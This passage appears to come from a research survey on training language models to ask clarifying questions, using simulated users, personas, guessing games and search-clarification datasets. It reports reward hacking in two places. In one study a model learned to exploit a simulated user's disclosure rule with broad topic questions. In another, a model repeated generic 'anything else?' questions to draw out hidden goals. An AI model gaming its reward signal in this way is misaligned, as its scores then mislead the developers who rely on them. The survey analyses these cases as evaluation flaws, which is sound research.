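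Each attempt then got credit for its score minus the average of the 32. Subtracting the average removes most of the credit for details the model can guess, such as the blue sky, because nearly every attempt will include them. The credit goes to the dialogue as a whole, though, so a pointless question in a good dialogue gets as much credit as the useful ones.

On the 78 test images, with the same patient user and one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2%.

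M R and colleagues also ran both models with no questions allowed. The untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, a difference well within the noise. This run tests whether training improved the score in ways other than asking questions. The model could have learned to guess what photographs in this collection tend to contain, to put more objects in its descriptions so that some happened to be right, or to notice hidden details that the rewritten requests gave away. Any of these would have raised the trained model's score even without questions.

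In this run, asking questions gained the untrained model about 13 points (27.7 minus 14.8) and the trained model about 65. Leaks and lucky guesses together account for at most 15 points, which suggests that the rewritten requests are good.

The comparison shows that the improvement comes from the conversation, but not how much of it comes from better questions. The trained model may simply have become better at copying the user's answers into its final description, which would also raise the score only when there are answers to copy.

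### What the model learned to ask

The simulated user was supposed to reveal one detail per question. M R and colleagues had a judge review 667 of its answers to the trained model, and 31% revealed two or more hidden details. The model had asked specifically for 18% of the revealed details. For another 81%, it had asked about the general topic, such as the background when the detail was the colour of the sky. The simulated user revealed the remaining 1% unprompted.

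M R and colleagues take this as a sign that the model earned its score without exploiting the simulator. That's partly fair, because the answers were on topic. But in training the model did find the weak spot in the disclosure rule: a broad question gets past the instruction to deflect open-ended ones if it names a topic. One small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, split the descriptions, rewrote the requests, played the user, judged the results and carried out this audit. If it misreads something in one of these roles, it may well misread it in the others.

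The questions also got longer, by 22 to 37 words each across the fixed-question conditions. Holding the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions constant shrinks the trained model's advantage over the untrained one from about 51 points to about 28. This adjustment is probably too harsh, since a good question often works by drawing out a longer answer. Still, a good part of the gain seems to come from asking for more at once, which would mean more reading and typing for a real person.

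The 78.2% is also a best case. With simulated users who lose patience and stop answering, the trained model recovered 69.1%. When it could decide when to stop, it recovered less in every condition because it stopped too early. That isn't surprising, as it had only been trained with the number of questions fixed in advance. M R and colleagues trained a second model with impatient users, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It did slightly worse than the first model even with impatient users (65.9% against 69.1%). This may be partly because the unweighted reward gives no extra credit for getting the important details early.

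They then tried the first model with 76 people, who got closer matches to a target photograph with it than with the untrained one.

### Rewarding the question

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, also mask key information in their tasks, which are drawn from real-world work, so the model receives only a partial specification. They use reinforcement learning to reward questions that bring out new information the user knows but would not have mentioned, such as specialist knowledge or a detailed requirement. M R and colleagues, by contrast, reward only the final description.

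Rewarding the question makes it easier to distinguish useful questions from useless ones during training. But the model may learn to ask questions that bring out new information without making any difference to the result.

The trained model, Qwen-2.5-7B, beat OpenAI's o3-mini by 18% on automatic measures. Human annotators favoured its questions by 42% and its final outlines by 28%. The outline figure is more important, because people ask for help to get a good outline. It is also smaller, as one would expect if some of the better questions didn't lead to better outlines. Neither rating shows how people would react to having to answer the questions in the middle of a job.

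### What the method presupposes

All of these procedures need a complete text to start from, and they treat that text as everything the user cares about.

The first assumption is safe for tool calls and for agent tasks that come with a grader, because someone has already had to write everything down. It is much less safe elsewhere. Only about 5% of Zhang and colleagues' real requests were usable, and only 24% of the image descriptions were, even though annotators had written those to be detailed. People who write long, careful requests may also want different things from people who write short ones, and the model needs to learn to question the people who write short ones.

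The second assumption matters more for what the model learns. The DOCCI annotators were describing photographs that already existed. They wrote down that a light pole extends to the left, so the full specification includes the pole and a model earns credit for finding it out. Someone who wanted a picture of a caution sign might not care about the pole but might care a lot about leaving room for a headline. A description of a photograph wouldn't mention that, so the simulated user says it has no preference. The trained model got a no-preference answer to 15% of its questions. Some of those questions were surely pointless, but others may have been good questions about things the annotator had no reason to mention.

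VagueBench has the same problem, since its simulated user deflects any question about something that isn't on its list. Training then discourages the model from asking about topics that the original text happened not to cover. This could do a lot of harm when someone is planning a wedding, though it does little in a spreadsheet task where the graders check only what the text covers.

Both teams acknowledge part of the problem. M R and colleagues point out that their users had a fixed picture to match, whereas people often have unsettled preferences or want the assistant to make some of the decisions. Zhang and colleagues mention shopping, where people find out what they want as they go. A text written before the conversation can't contain a preference that the conversation created.

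## Giving a simulated user private goals and preferences

A builder can also leave a short request unchanged, such as "Can you suggest a pasta recipe?", and invent the person who sent it. The builder gives the simulated user a profile (vegetarian, cooks for two small children, dislikes cream), which serves as the full specification. This method avoids the need for long, complete requests, which are scarce, because a builder can pair one short request with a hundred profiles to make a hundred episodes.

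Profiles mostly hold preferences, which are harder to write down and check than facts. If the fact is that Jay needs 60 snowballs, a program can test whether the model found that out. But a preference may be a matter of degree, as when someone has little interest in musicals but would sit through one with the children. It may also depend on something else, as when a traveller who hates early flights might take one to save €200. Or the user may not have formed a preference yet. For example, many people have no view on private dining rooms until asked.

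### Invented people with everyday requests

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) built an early version of this setup in *STaR-GATE*. They took 550 opening requests from a public dataset, such as a question about which wine goes with steak, and had GPT-4 write 110 *personas*, descriptions of invented people. In each of two training sets, they paired every one of 250 requests with every one of 50 personas. They did the same with 50 requests and 10 personas for the test set, for a total of 25,500 pairs. For each pair, GPT-4 then read the persona and wrote the ideal answer for that person.

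The small Mistral model being trained sees only the request and asks up to three questions, which a larger Mistral model answers in character. The score is the probability that the small model, as it was before this training, gives to the ideal answer after reading the conversation. If the ideal answer is a vegetarian lasagne, a conversation in which the user mentions not eating meat raises that probability much more than one about saucepans. Andukuri and colleagues ran ten conversations for each pair and fine-tuned the model on the questions from the highest-scoring one.

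A model trained only to ask questions can forget how to answer, so the researchers added the model's own final answer to each training example. When they used GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model began making things up, probably because those answers drew on parts of the persona that the conversation hadn't revealed. After two rounds of training, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of the test tasks, where 50% would mean no improvement.

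### Goals taken from finished work

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) took its hidden goals from existing material: 100 articles from the website Medium, 600 programming problems and 200 hard maths problems. The researchers summarised each article, and GPT-4o-mini played a person who wants that article written. The simulated user copies the style of the earlier user messages and is instructed to behave like a typical user.

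They reward each reply for what happens after it. From any point in a conversation, they simulate the next few turns and score the whole:

reward = match with the goal − length penalty + engagement

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A question earns no reward by itself, but it gets credit if the user's reply leads to a better article.

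They trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the last one with the original model and with the original model instructed to ask questions. All figures are out of 100.

| Task | Measure | Original | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Overlap in wording with the real article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code | Programs that pass the tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths | Correct answers | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
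| Article | Interactivity, rated by a language model | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the better of the two comparison models. The gains in points are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0. Interactivity rose far more, but the reward includes a rating of a very similar trait, so training encouraged it. On the article score, a good article scores badly if it is worded differently from the original.

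When Zhang and colleagues ran this trained model on VagueBench, it asked a question on 3.2% of intent-vague requests and 4.4% of fully vague ones, up from 0.8% and 1.2% before training. The same Llama model trained with their own method asked on 76.6% and 82.0%. VagueBench favors that method, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures to the narrow range of tasks in CollabLLM. Another possible reason is that a user with a particular article in mind can correct a draft, so the model can learn the goal from the corrections without asking first.

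*UserRL* (2025) provides eight environments with simulated users through a common interface. In its experiments, reinforcement learning worked only after some fine-tuning on examples, and scoring whole conversations worked better than scoring each turn separately. The trained models also did well with simulated users they hadn't encountered before, and with real people in some tests. Zhang and colleagues do reward each question separately, but part of their reward depends on the final answers. Removing that part lowered their answer score by 0.06 to 0.07, while removing the immediate credit for information gained lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.04. Both papers' results suggest that the end of the conversation is a better guide than immediate credit to whether a question was worth asking.

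### Film tastes

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts from real people's film ratings in the MovieLens dataset, which a language model had turned into a written profile of each person. One profile lists action, adventure, fantasy and comedy as genres and Steven Spielberg among the directors. It also includes a "limited interest" in animated musical dramas, a rare case of a graded preference in the full specification.

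Gemini 2.0 sorts the items in the profile from general to specific and writes a question for each one. The researchers then delete the items one at a time, the most specific first, until the profile is empty. Each deletion gives a training example in which the model sees the remaining profile and has to produce the question that would recover the deleted item. Because of this order, the model learns to ask general questions first, beginning with genre and decade, then directors and visual style, and finally special effects and humour.

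The model learns by copying good questions, without a reward. In the test, it starts with an empty profile and asks up to ten questions, and the simulated user replies "No Preference" when the true profile has no answer. Fine-tuning Gemma 7B, a small Google model, raised the overlap between the recovered and true profiles from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, two measures of shared wording. Some of the gain may come from learning the headings that the profiles tend to share. The scores also don't measure whether the person would get better film recommendations.

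### Preferences the user won't state

In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated users who hint at their preferences instead of stating them. One persona is Yining, a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. Her hidden preference is for someone to listen without judging or advising. The full specification also describes her reactions. She opens up if the assistant acknowledges the pressure she is under, but gives shorter answers and withdraws if it offers advice or mentions successful designers. She rarely states her needs, so the model has to infer them from her replies.

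Claude Sonnet 4 expanded short existing profiles into 128 training personas, four for each of 32 types of hidden preference. The same model plays the user and scores each conversation from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.70 counts as success.

Standard training subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each attempt's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards for that prompt. Wang and colleagues keep the subtraction but divide by the spread across all personas with the same type of preference, so that a trivial difference in reward no longer counts as much as a large one. Suppose two attempts with one persona score 0.50 and 0.52, and two attempts with another persona of the same type score 0.2 and 0.8. The standard method turns both pairs into −1 and +1. Wang and colleagues' method turns the first pair into about −0.05 and +0.05 and the second into about −1.4 and +1.4.

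With this change, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 63.8% of conversations with new personas, compared with 54.6% under standard training and 38.5% when the spread was calculated across the whole batch. Wang and colleagues give no figure for the untrained model, and no human checked the scores.

### Goals in planning problems

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) specifies the hidden goals exactly. It uses planning problems, where a robot has to find a series of actions that reaches a goal. In a block-stacking problem, the user might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and the robot's arm holding block 2, but the robot is given only the first of these goals. A program generated the problems and randomly removed between one and five goals from each. The model also sees the user's intended plan, which relies on some mistaken beliefs about the starting position. The model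 succeeds only if it names every goal and adds no others.

The study involved no training, and the models asked questions only when told to. Asking raised Gemma-4-26B's score from 13% to 42% on the block problems but lowered Qwen3.5-27B's from 52% to 37% on problems about planetary rovers. After asking, the models more often added goals that the user didn't have. The simulated user, another language model, often listed every goal outright and sometimes said false things. The test therefore reveals little about which questions were good, a problem that disclosure rules are meant to prevent.

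### What the simulated user may reveal

In VagueBench, the simulated user reveals every hidden detail that a question matches in meaning and deflects all other questions, as in the article example. Zhang and colleagues add three rules that stop it from giving away more:

1. Volunteer nothing. In the Palo Alto restaurant example, "any requirements for your meal?" comes close to several details but matches only the occasion. The user mentions the business dinner and keeps quiet about the private room.
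2. Reveal each detail once. A repeated question gets "I mentioned that earlier" or the same value again, and earns no more credit.
3. Give no hints. The stock replies that deflect a question, such as "I haven't decided yet", contain no clue to what is hidden.

Under these rules, the language model that plays the user must still judge which details a question matches. Another builder might decide that "any requirements?" matches all of the details, or none. Zhang and colleagues checked how accurately their software identifies the details revealed in a reply. On 50 replies, it agreed with two human readers almost as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.79 and 0.80, against 0.84). This check doesn't test whether the simulated user should have revealed those details.

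Simulated users also make mistakes under clear instructions. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a test with simulated users of varying temperament. The simulated user made an error serious enough to affect the task in 28% of the conversations. The researchers also point out that language models playing users tend to be helpful unless told otherwise, which makes them easy to exploit.

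### "Is there anything else?"

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, saw this happen in training. They worked with τ-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. A second, very small model (Qwen3-1.7B) watches the agent's actions and decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward is the rise in the probability that it gives to the customer's true goal:

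reward = (1/L) log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − (1/L) log P(goal | conversation)

Here L is the length of the goal in tokens. One customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a gift card. Asking her to confirm the exchange only gets her to repeat herself, so the average log probability falls from −3.26 to −3.32 and the reward is −0.05. Asking how she wants to pay gets her to give the gift card number, and the reward is 0.65. Without a question, the reward is exactly 0.

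τ-Bench's standard customer has instructions to reveal information gradually. When the model asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the customer treated it as a cue for the next part of the goal. The model soon learned to repeat questions like this one, which earned high rewards in any conversation and required no understanding of the task. A real customer can answer such a question too, but only with whatever comes to mind, whereas the simulated one has the complete list in front of it.

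Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a stricter customer, who answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked" and reveals details only when asked specific questions. They tested with the standard customer. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| Who asks the questions | Shop tasks solved (%) | Airline tasks solved (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
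| Nobody | 16.5 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Untrained small model | 16.5 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| Trained small model | 18.3 | 17.3 | 1.3 |
| Nobody, but the customer states the whole goal at the start | 20.0 | 16.0 | 0 |

The gains are small. With 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, training added about two successes in the shop and one or two at the airline. This agent had little room to improve because it fails most tasks even when it knows the whole goal. The better evidence is that the trained model helped all five agents tested, raising average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. It also asked far fewer questions than the untrained model.

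The effect of the strict customer alone is unclear. Deng and colleagues noticed the failure in preliminary experiments but give no figures for it, and their published comparisons vary the reward but not the customer. However, M R and colleagues' model found a similar weakness when it learned to ask about whole topics at once, so the failure is probably not specific to one customer-service test.

### Can another model guess the profile?

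A profile written by a language model may contain only what such a model expects of that kind of person. If GPT-4 invents a bistro owner who likes art and music, another model trained on similar text can probably guess how she likes to eat. Training would then reward the model for recognising types of people, and it would do badly with a real bistro owner who mostly eats instant noodles.

Andukuri and colleagues ran a relevant control in which the wrong persona answered the questions, and measured whether the conversation still made the right person's ideal answer more probable. It did so more and more over the rounds of training, though the probabilities stayed much lower than with the right persona. They attribute this to overlap between the personas. For example, June, who owns a small bistro, can give answers that suit Reece, who enjoys cooking. This is roughly what we would expect from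 the objection, since a single author wrote all ten test personas, but most of the benefit still depended on asking the right person.

Their design also limits guessing at the start. They paired every persona with every request, so the request gives no clue about who sent it. The model can start guessing after the first answer, which reveals that the user owns a bistro.

Wang and colleagues hide less about their personas. Before the conversation starts, the model reads that Yining is insecure and waits to see whether someone will judge her. Wang and colleagues list her preference and reactions as hidden, but not her scenario, which ends with her wanting to talk about feeling worn down rather than get another list of things to do better. If the model also receives the scenario, it knows what she wants before she writes anything.

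Drawing preferences at random, as Sikes and Sreedharan do with goals, makes them impossible to guess from a stereotype. But real preferences are related to each other, so a model that has learned that a user is vegan shouldn't ask about cheese. Profiles based on records of real behaviour, such as the film ratings, are a better compromise, although a language model still chose what to include in them.

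Builders can also check for guessing by testing the trained model without letting it ask questions, as M R and colleagues did with their image descriptions. If the score stays high, the model is guessing. Wang and colleagues compare only training methods, so much of their 63.8% could come from guessing based on the persona.

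## Guessing games as practice for asking questions

It is hard to check whether a model has understood an invented person's preferences, and a model may be able to guess them from the type of person. Twenty Questions avoids both problems. One player thinks of a word, and the other has twenty yes-or-no questions to find it.

Each game is an episode whose full specification is a single secret word. The visible request contains only the rules and perhaps a category or a list of possible words. The disclosure rule is to answer any yes-or-no question about the word truthfully. A program can score the game just by comparing the final guess with the secret word.

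Limiting the player to yes-or-no answers also keeps it from giving away hidden details in reply to a vague or broad question, as the richer simulators sometimes did.

### What a question is worth

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, use a version of the game with a fixed set of 157 words, in categories such as animals, fruits, furniture and musical instruments. Seven yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 2⁷ = 128 words, and eight can distinguish 256, so a player who splits the remaining words as evenly as possible each time needs up to eight questions.

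If the answer always falls on the larger side of the split, the number of words left goes from 157 to 79, 40, 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, which takes eight questions. Some words take only seven, so a perfect player averages about 7.4. Naming the word can take one more turn.

The same logarithm measures how uncertain the player is, in units called bits, and a good question removes as many bits as possible on average. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, work this out for the case where every candidate is equally likely. For a yes-or-no question, their result comes to

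average information = log₂ N − (Y/N) log₂ Y − (M/N) log₂ M

N is the number of candidates left, Y is the number for which the answer is yes, and M is the number for which it is no. The result is largest, at 1 bit, when Y and M are equal. The table applies the formula to the first question of a game with 157 words, assuming ten are fruits.

| First question | Words for "yes" | Words for "no" | Average information (bits) |
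|---|---|---|---|
| One that splits the words in half | 79 | 78 | 1.00 |
| One that splits them about one to two | 52 | 105 | 0.92 |
| "Is it a fruit?" | 10 | 147 | 0.34 |
| "Is it a violin?" | 1 | 156 | 0.06 |

A question that splits the possible words somewhat unevenly loses little information, but a very uneven split usually wastes the turn. The answer to "Is it a fruit?" is no in 94% of games, which leaves 147 words that can still take up to eight questions to narrow down to one.

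A model that keeps asking about one category at a time wastes many questions. Wang and colleagues list 17 categories. If they were equal in size, the model would need about nine questions on average to find the category and three or four more to find the word. In the worst case it would need 16 + 4 = 20 questions and have no turn left to name the word. A model that only guessed words would win 13% of its games.

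### From testing algorithms to training models

Psychologists used the game long before anyone trained language models with it. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites work going back to 1966 in which children move from testing single possibilities to asking questions that narrow down the possibilities. The last and first rows of the table differ in the same way.

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) turned the game into a standard training task for language models. It has eight tasks, each with recorded games to learn from and a simulator to play against. In two of them, Twenty Questions and Guess My City, the model tries to find a secret by asking questions. Abdulhai and colleagues built the collection to compare reinforcement learning methods, not to measure how well models talk to people, and they write that their simulated players may behave very differently from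 humans.

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, hoped for something more general. Their method, PAPRIKA, trains a model on ten groups of tasks that all require it to gather information:

- Twenty Questions and Guess My City
- Wordle and Mastermind, where the model guesses a hidden word or code and learns how close it was
- Battleship and Minesweeper
- a murder mystery and a customer-service conversation, with a language model in the other roles
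- a puzzle about finding the rule that turns one row of cells into the next
- a *bandit* problem, where the model tries several slot machines and then has to name the one that pays best

Llama-3.1-8B played most of the training problems 20 times each. For each problem, Tajwar and colleagues kept the game that succeeded in the fewest turns and paired it with a randomly chosen worse one. They fine-tuned the model to imitate the winning games, then trained it to prefer the better game in each pair. After training on about 22,500 games, average success across the ten groups rose to 1.47 times its starting level.

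To see whether the skill was general, they trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth. Success on the bandit problem rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, but they list only one test problem for that group, so this is weak evidence about other bandit problems. The model also improved on the other left-out groups they show, but barely on Mastermind.

An independent test was less encouraging. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) ran the released PAPRIKA model on their own version of Guess My City, with 40 large cities and a limit of 30 turns. A player who splits the remaining cities as evenly as possible with each question needs at most six questions, because log₂ 40 is about 5.32. In one condition the model saw the cities still possible at each turn, and in the other it saw only the conversation.

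| Model | Sees the remaining cities | Games won (%) | Turns per game | Bits per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | Yes | 100 | 9.3 | 0.64 |
| PAPRIKA | Yes | 100 | 9.6 | 0.63 |
| Original Llama | No | 81 | 18.7 | 0.35 |
| PAPRIKA | No | 78 | 17.2 | 0.40 |

With 120 games per row, the differences between the two models are small enough to be noise. PAPRIKA's training included Guess My City, so this tests transfer to a slightly different version of the game. Pedrozo and colleagues' different rules and cities may explain some of the shortfall, but a general skill should carry over to their version.

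### Rewarding each question for its information

In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model for the quality of each question instead of for winning. They trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, on Twenty Questions with animals. For each proposed question, GPT-5 estimated the probability of each answer for each of 200 animals. The reward was the average information from the formula above, extended to include the answer "maybe". The model wrote out its reasoning before each question, and training adjusted that reasoning too.

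The trained model also won more games than the original when the secrets were plants, celebrities or countries, none of which it had practised on. A version trained to ask without reasoning transferred less reliably and did worse than the original on plants.

Software can also select good questions without training the model to ask them. Kobalczyk and colleagues have the model draft several possible solutions to a task and several questions about them. The system then asks whichever question splits the drafts most evenly. They found that this worked better than having the model simply think of a good question, both in Twenty Questions and in writing code from an incomplete description. However, it takes extra computation at every turn. When Kriz and colleagues timed a related method that also does its calculations during the game, it took 2,376 seconds per game, compared with 39 for their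 trained model.

### Tests outside the games

Most of this evidence is about transfer from one game to another. Tajwar and colleagues also ran six standard tests of general ability, such as chat, maths and following instructions, and PAPRIKA scored about the same as the original model. This suggests that it hadn't started to question everyone, which would probably have lowered its scores. But these tests don't measure whether a model asks when a user leaves something out.

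The closest test outside games uses MediQ, a simulated medical consultation. The model receives part of a patient's information and a multiple-choice question, and can ask the patient for more. GPT-5 plays the patient and has the full record. Kriz and colleagues allowed exactly five questions, after which a separate copy of GPT-5 chose the answer.

They describe the result as transfer from Twenty Questions to clinical dialogue, but they tested a separate model, trained on guessing games about diseases instead of animals, with the diseases drawn from MediQ's own list of answers. On 95 skin cases whose diagnoses were not in the training lists, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7%. On 92 cases from specialties outside the training games, it rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. These gains are four and five more correct cases, and the margins of error overlap. GPT-5 also gave the right answer a higher probability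 in both sets, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real, though small.

MediQ also leaves limited room for questions to help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a mid-sized model gets roughly 60% to 70% of MediQ's cases right from the initial information alone.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested a game-trained model on vague requests from real people. Such a test would take little work because PAPRIKA is public. PAPRIKA also started from the same Llama model that hardly ever asked a question on VagueBench, so even a modest effect would be easy to see.

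### Does the analogy hold?

In a guessing game, the model has to keep track of what the secret could be and ask the question that rules out the most possibilities. Handling a vague request seems to take the same skill, with the user's wishes as the secret, which is the argument for training on games. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), which trains two small Qwen models on Twenty Questions, describes the game as representative of a broad class of information-seeking problems.

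The analogy depends on several features of the game, starting with the list of candidates. A question can split the candidates evenly only if there is a list of them, and in training the builder supplies it. Kriz and colleagues tested the effect of a narrow list by training a model on 100 mammals and then having it guess animals of all kinds. During training, "Is it a mammal?" gave the model no information, because the answer was always yes. The trained model did worse than the untrained one on animals that weren't mammals. It also did worse on mammals than a model trained on a wider range of animals. A builder who trains a model on a narrow list of possible user wishes risks the same result.

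With real requests, the model has to come up with the possibilities itself, and Gao and colleagues' game shows how much harder that is. The model receives the research problem from a published paper and can ask 100 questions to work out the paper's main idea. Another model reads the paper and answers yes, no or unknown. Every ten questions, the first model writes its best guess, and three judges score it from 1 to 10. Gao and colleagues used 200 recent papers and six models.

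A hundred answers with three options each can carry up to 158 bits, far more than the model should need. But most of the progress came in the first 30 questions, and three of the six models gained almost nothing from the remaining 70.

The researchers then let four models propose a question each and had one model choose among the proposals. After 30 rounds, scores were between 5.19 and 5.34 whichever model chose, and the weaker models scored more than a point higher than when they played alone. Weaker models also caught up when they received a survey of possible directions that included the right idea. So they could recognise a good question or idea but had trouble producing one.

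Games with known candidates mostly train a model to narrow down possibilities, but clarifying a request also requires thinking of those possibilities, which is harder. When someone types "Help me work on this article", the model can easily think of a summary, a translation or an edit. It may never think to ask about a less obvious wish, and practice at guessing animals does little to teach it to.

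### One-word answers

In Twenty Questions, the secret is one word and every reply is yes or no. These simplifications make the game easy to score but leave out things a model needs when working with real users.

Allowing only yes-or-no replies trains the model to ask questions that are often inefficient. In *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), models could ask anything about a hidden object except what it is. Llama-3.3 70B found the object in 32.1% of games when it could ask only yes-or-no questions and in 39.4% when it could ask freely, though most of its questions were still yes-or-no. When the rules required open questions, such as what the object is made of, it succeeded in 97.4% of games. Open questions should also work better with users, since "What format would you like?" can replace several yes-or-no questions.

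Kobalczyk and colleagues point out, however, that a question listing every possible solution would identify the one the user wants in a single turn, but would make the user read the whole list. They prefer questions with a few possible answers that divide the solutions evenly.

Because the secret is a single word, the model also has little to do once it has found it. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same completed games of Twenty Questions and asked each to name the secret. Stronger models named it more often, so some losses come from poor use of good information. Using the answers is harder with a real request, because the model has to turn several of them into an article or a program and can satisfy some of the user's wishes but miss others. In a game, the best question splits the remaining words evenly, because every wrong word is equally wrong. Two readings of a real request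 may lead to nearly the same response, so a question that separates them may be of little use.

### Needing to ask, and being allowed to

A model that answers immediately in the 157-word game wins less than 1% of the time, so the right first move is always a question. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) points out that with users, a model also has to decide whether to ask at all. Models can't practice this decision in the games, and a model trained only on them might learn to question people whose requests were complete, so builders have to add episodes in which the request is already complete.

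Games could still teach a model when to stop. Huang and colleagues tested this skill on structured problems in which a known number of facts is missing. When asked directly, models almost always recognised that something was missing. But on logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often answered before they had enough information. In Twenty Questions, their questions narrowed down the candidates well at first but were worse at separating the last few. Training that rewards a correct final guess would discourage both answering too early and asking weak questions near the end.

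The other player in these games also never gets tired or bored. The model isn't penalised for asking twenty questions as long as it finds the word, although PAPRIKA does favour the shortest winning game. Kobalczyk and colleagues include a penalty for each question in their formula, while Huang and colleagues treat all questions as equally burdensome and name this as a limitation. Huang and colleagues also found that models often gathered more of what they needed when they spread the same number of questions over more turns. This makes sense because each question can build on the last answer, but a real person would have to wait and reply more times.

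Kobalczyk and colleagues note that people sometimes answer wrongly or don't know the answer, and treat both as random noise. In a guessing game, the player who chose the word always knows it, but a real user may not have formed the preference yet, so their "no" may only mean that they haven't thought about it.

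## Hidden intents from search-engine clarification data

The designer of a guessing game supplies the list of possible secrets. For a real request, someone has to list what the user might want, and search engine researchers were doing this long before anyone trained chat assistants to ask questions.

Search queries are short, and many could mean several things. A search engine can handle this by *diversifying* its results, so that the first page has something for each likely meaning. To test how well engines do this, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems, released 300 queries between 2009 and 2014, most of them with a list of what a searcher might want. The list for the query about the musician Neil Young includes albums to buy, a biography, lyrics or sheet music, and tour dates. TREC also supplied judgments of which web pages are relevant to each item.

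A conversational assistant can return only one reply. That reply may cover several meanings, as with many of the factual questions in AmbigQA, but often the assistant has to ask which one the user intends. Each item on a TREC list can then serve as a hidden intent.

### Four collections

| | Qulac | ClariQ | MIMICS (largest part) | StackExchange data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 198 queries | 298 queries | 414,362 queries | 77,097 forum posts |
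| Intent descriptions | 762, from TREC | 1,070, mostly from TREC | None | None |
| Who wrote the questions | Crowd workers and two experts | Crowd workers and two experts | Bing's software | Other forum users |
| Who answered | Crowd workers | Crowd workers | Searchers, by clicking | The post's author |
| What the answers rest on | One intent description | One intent description | What the searcher wanted | The author's own problem |

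Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues built the Qulac dataset for *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019). For each query, two crowd workers ran a web search, read the first three pages of results and wrote six clarifying questions each. Two experts then deleted bad and duplicate questions and wrote new ones for any intent that no question covered. Other workers wrote the answers. Each of them saw a query, one intent description and one question, and replied as if they had typed the query with that intent in mind. If the description didn't answer the question, they marked it "No answer". Qulac contains 2,639 questions and 10,277 question–answer pairs.

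ClariQ extends Qulac and was released for a competition (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020, *ConvAI3*). *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) describes the full set. Expert annotators turned each keyword query into something a person might say to an assistant, so "worm" became "I'm looking for information on worm". They also scored how much each request needs a clarifying question, from 1 to 4, and agreed well (kappa 0.78). The rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. For example, "Gmat prep classes" became "How to prepare for the GMAT?", which someone looking for a class might not ask.

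*MIMICS* (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020) is far larger but has no intent descriptions. It contains queries from Bing's logs for September 2019, each with the question Bing displayed and its two to five clickable answers. In the largest part, 95% of the questions are the same generic line, "select one to refine your search", and only 17% of the queries drew any clicks. A second part has 64,007 queries, each with several different sets of options. In a third, trained annotators rated the quality of 2,832 query–question pairs. MIMICS-Duo, a 2022 addition of about a thousand queries, supports both offline and online evaluation, according to *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022).

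The clicks in MIMICS show how often people chose each option, which Qulac's records don't. A task builder could use these frequencies to draw common intents more often than rare ones. But MIMICS doesn't show what searchers wanted when they ignored the options.

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, collected posts from three technical help forums on the StackExchange network. They kept the original version of each post, the first question another user asked in the comments, and the poster's response, either a reply or an edit to the post. In one example, the poster wants help with environment variables and a commenter asks which version of Ubuntu they have. The missing information in these posts is real, because the poster left it out and then supplied it. Researchers recover hidden intents from chat logs in much the same way.

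Rao and Daumé trained a model to rank possible questions by their expected usefulness:

value(question) = Σ P(answer | post, question) × U(post + answer)

The sum runs over the possible answers, P is the probability of getting each one, and U is a score for how complete the post would be with that answer added. Asking for the Ubuntu version scores well because almost any answer would help, while asking about the make of the author's wifi card scores badly because the answer has nothing to do with environment variables.

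### Turning a record into an episode

One Qulac record has the query "trombone for sale". TREC's general description of the query is about buying a trombone, but the intent in this record is "good places to sell a used trombone", so the obvious guess is wrong. The table shows what each part of the record would do in a training episode.

| Part of the record | Content | Use in the episode |
|---|---|---|
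| Query | "trombone for sale" | Visible request |
| Intent description | "good places to sell a used trombone" | The simulated user's secret |
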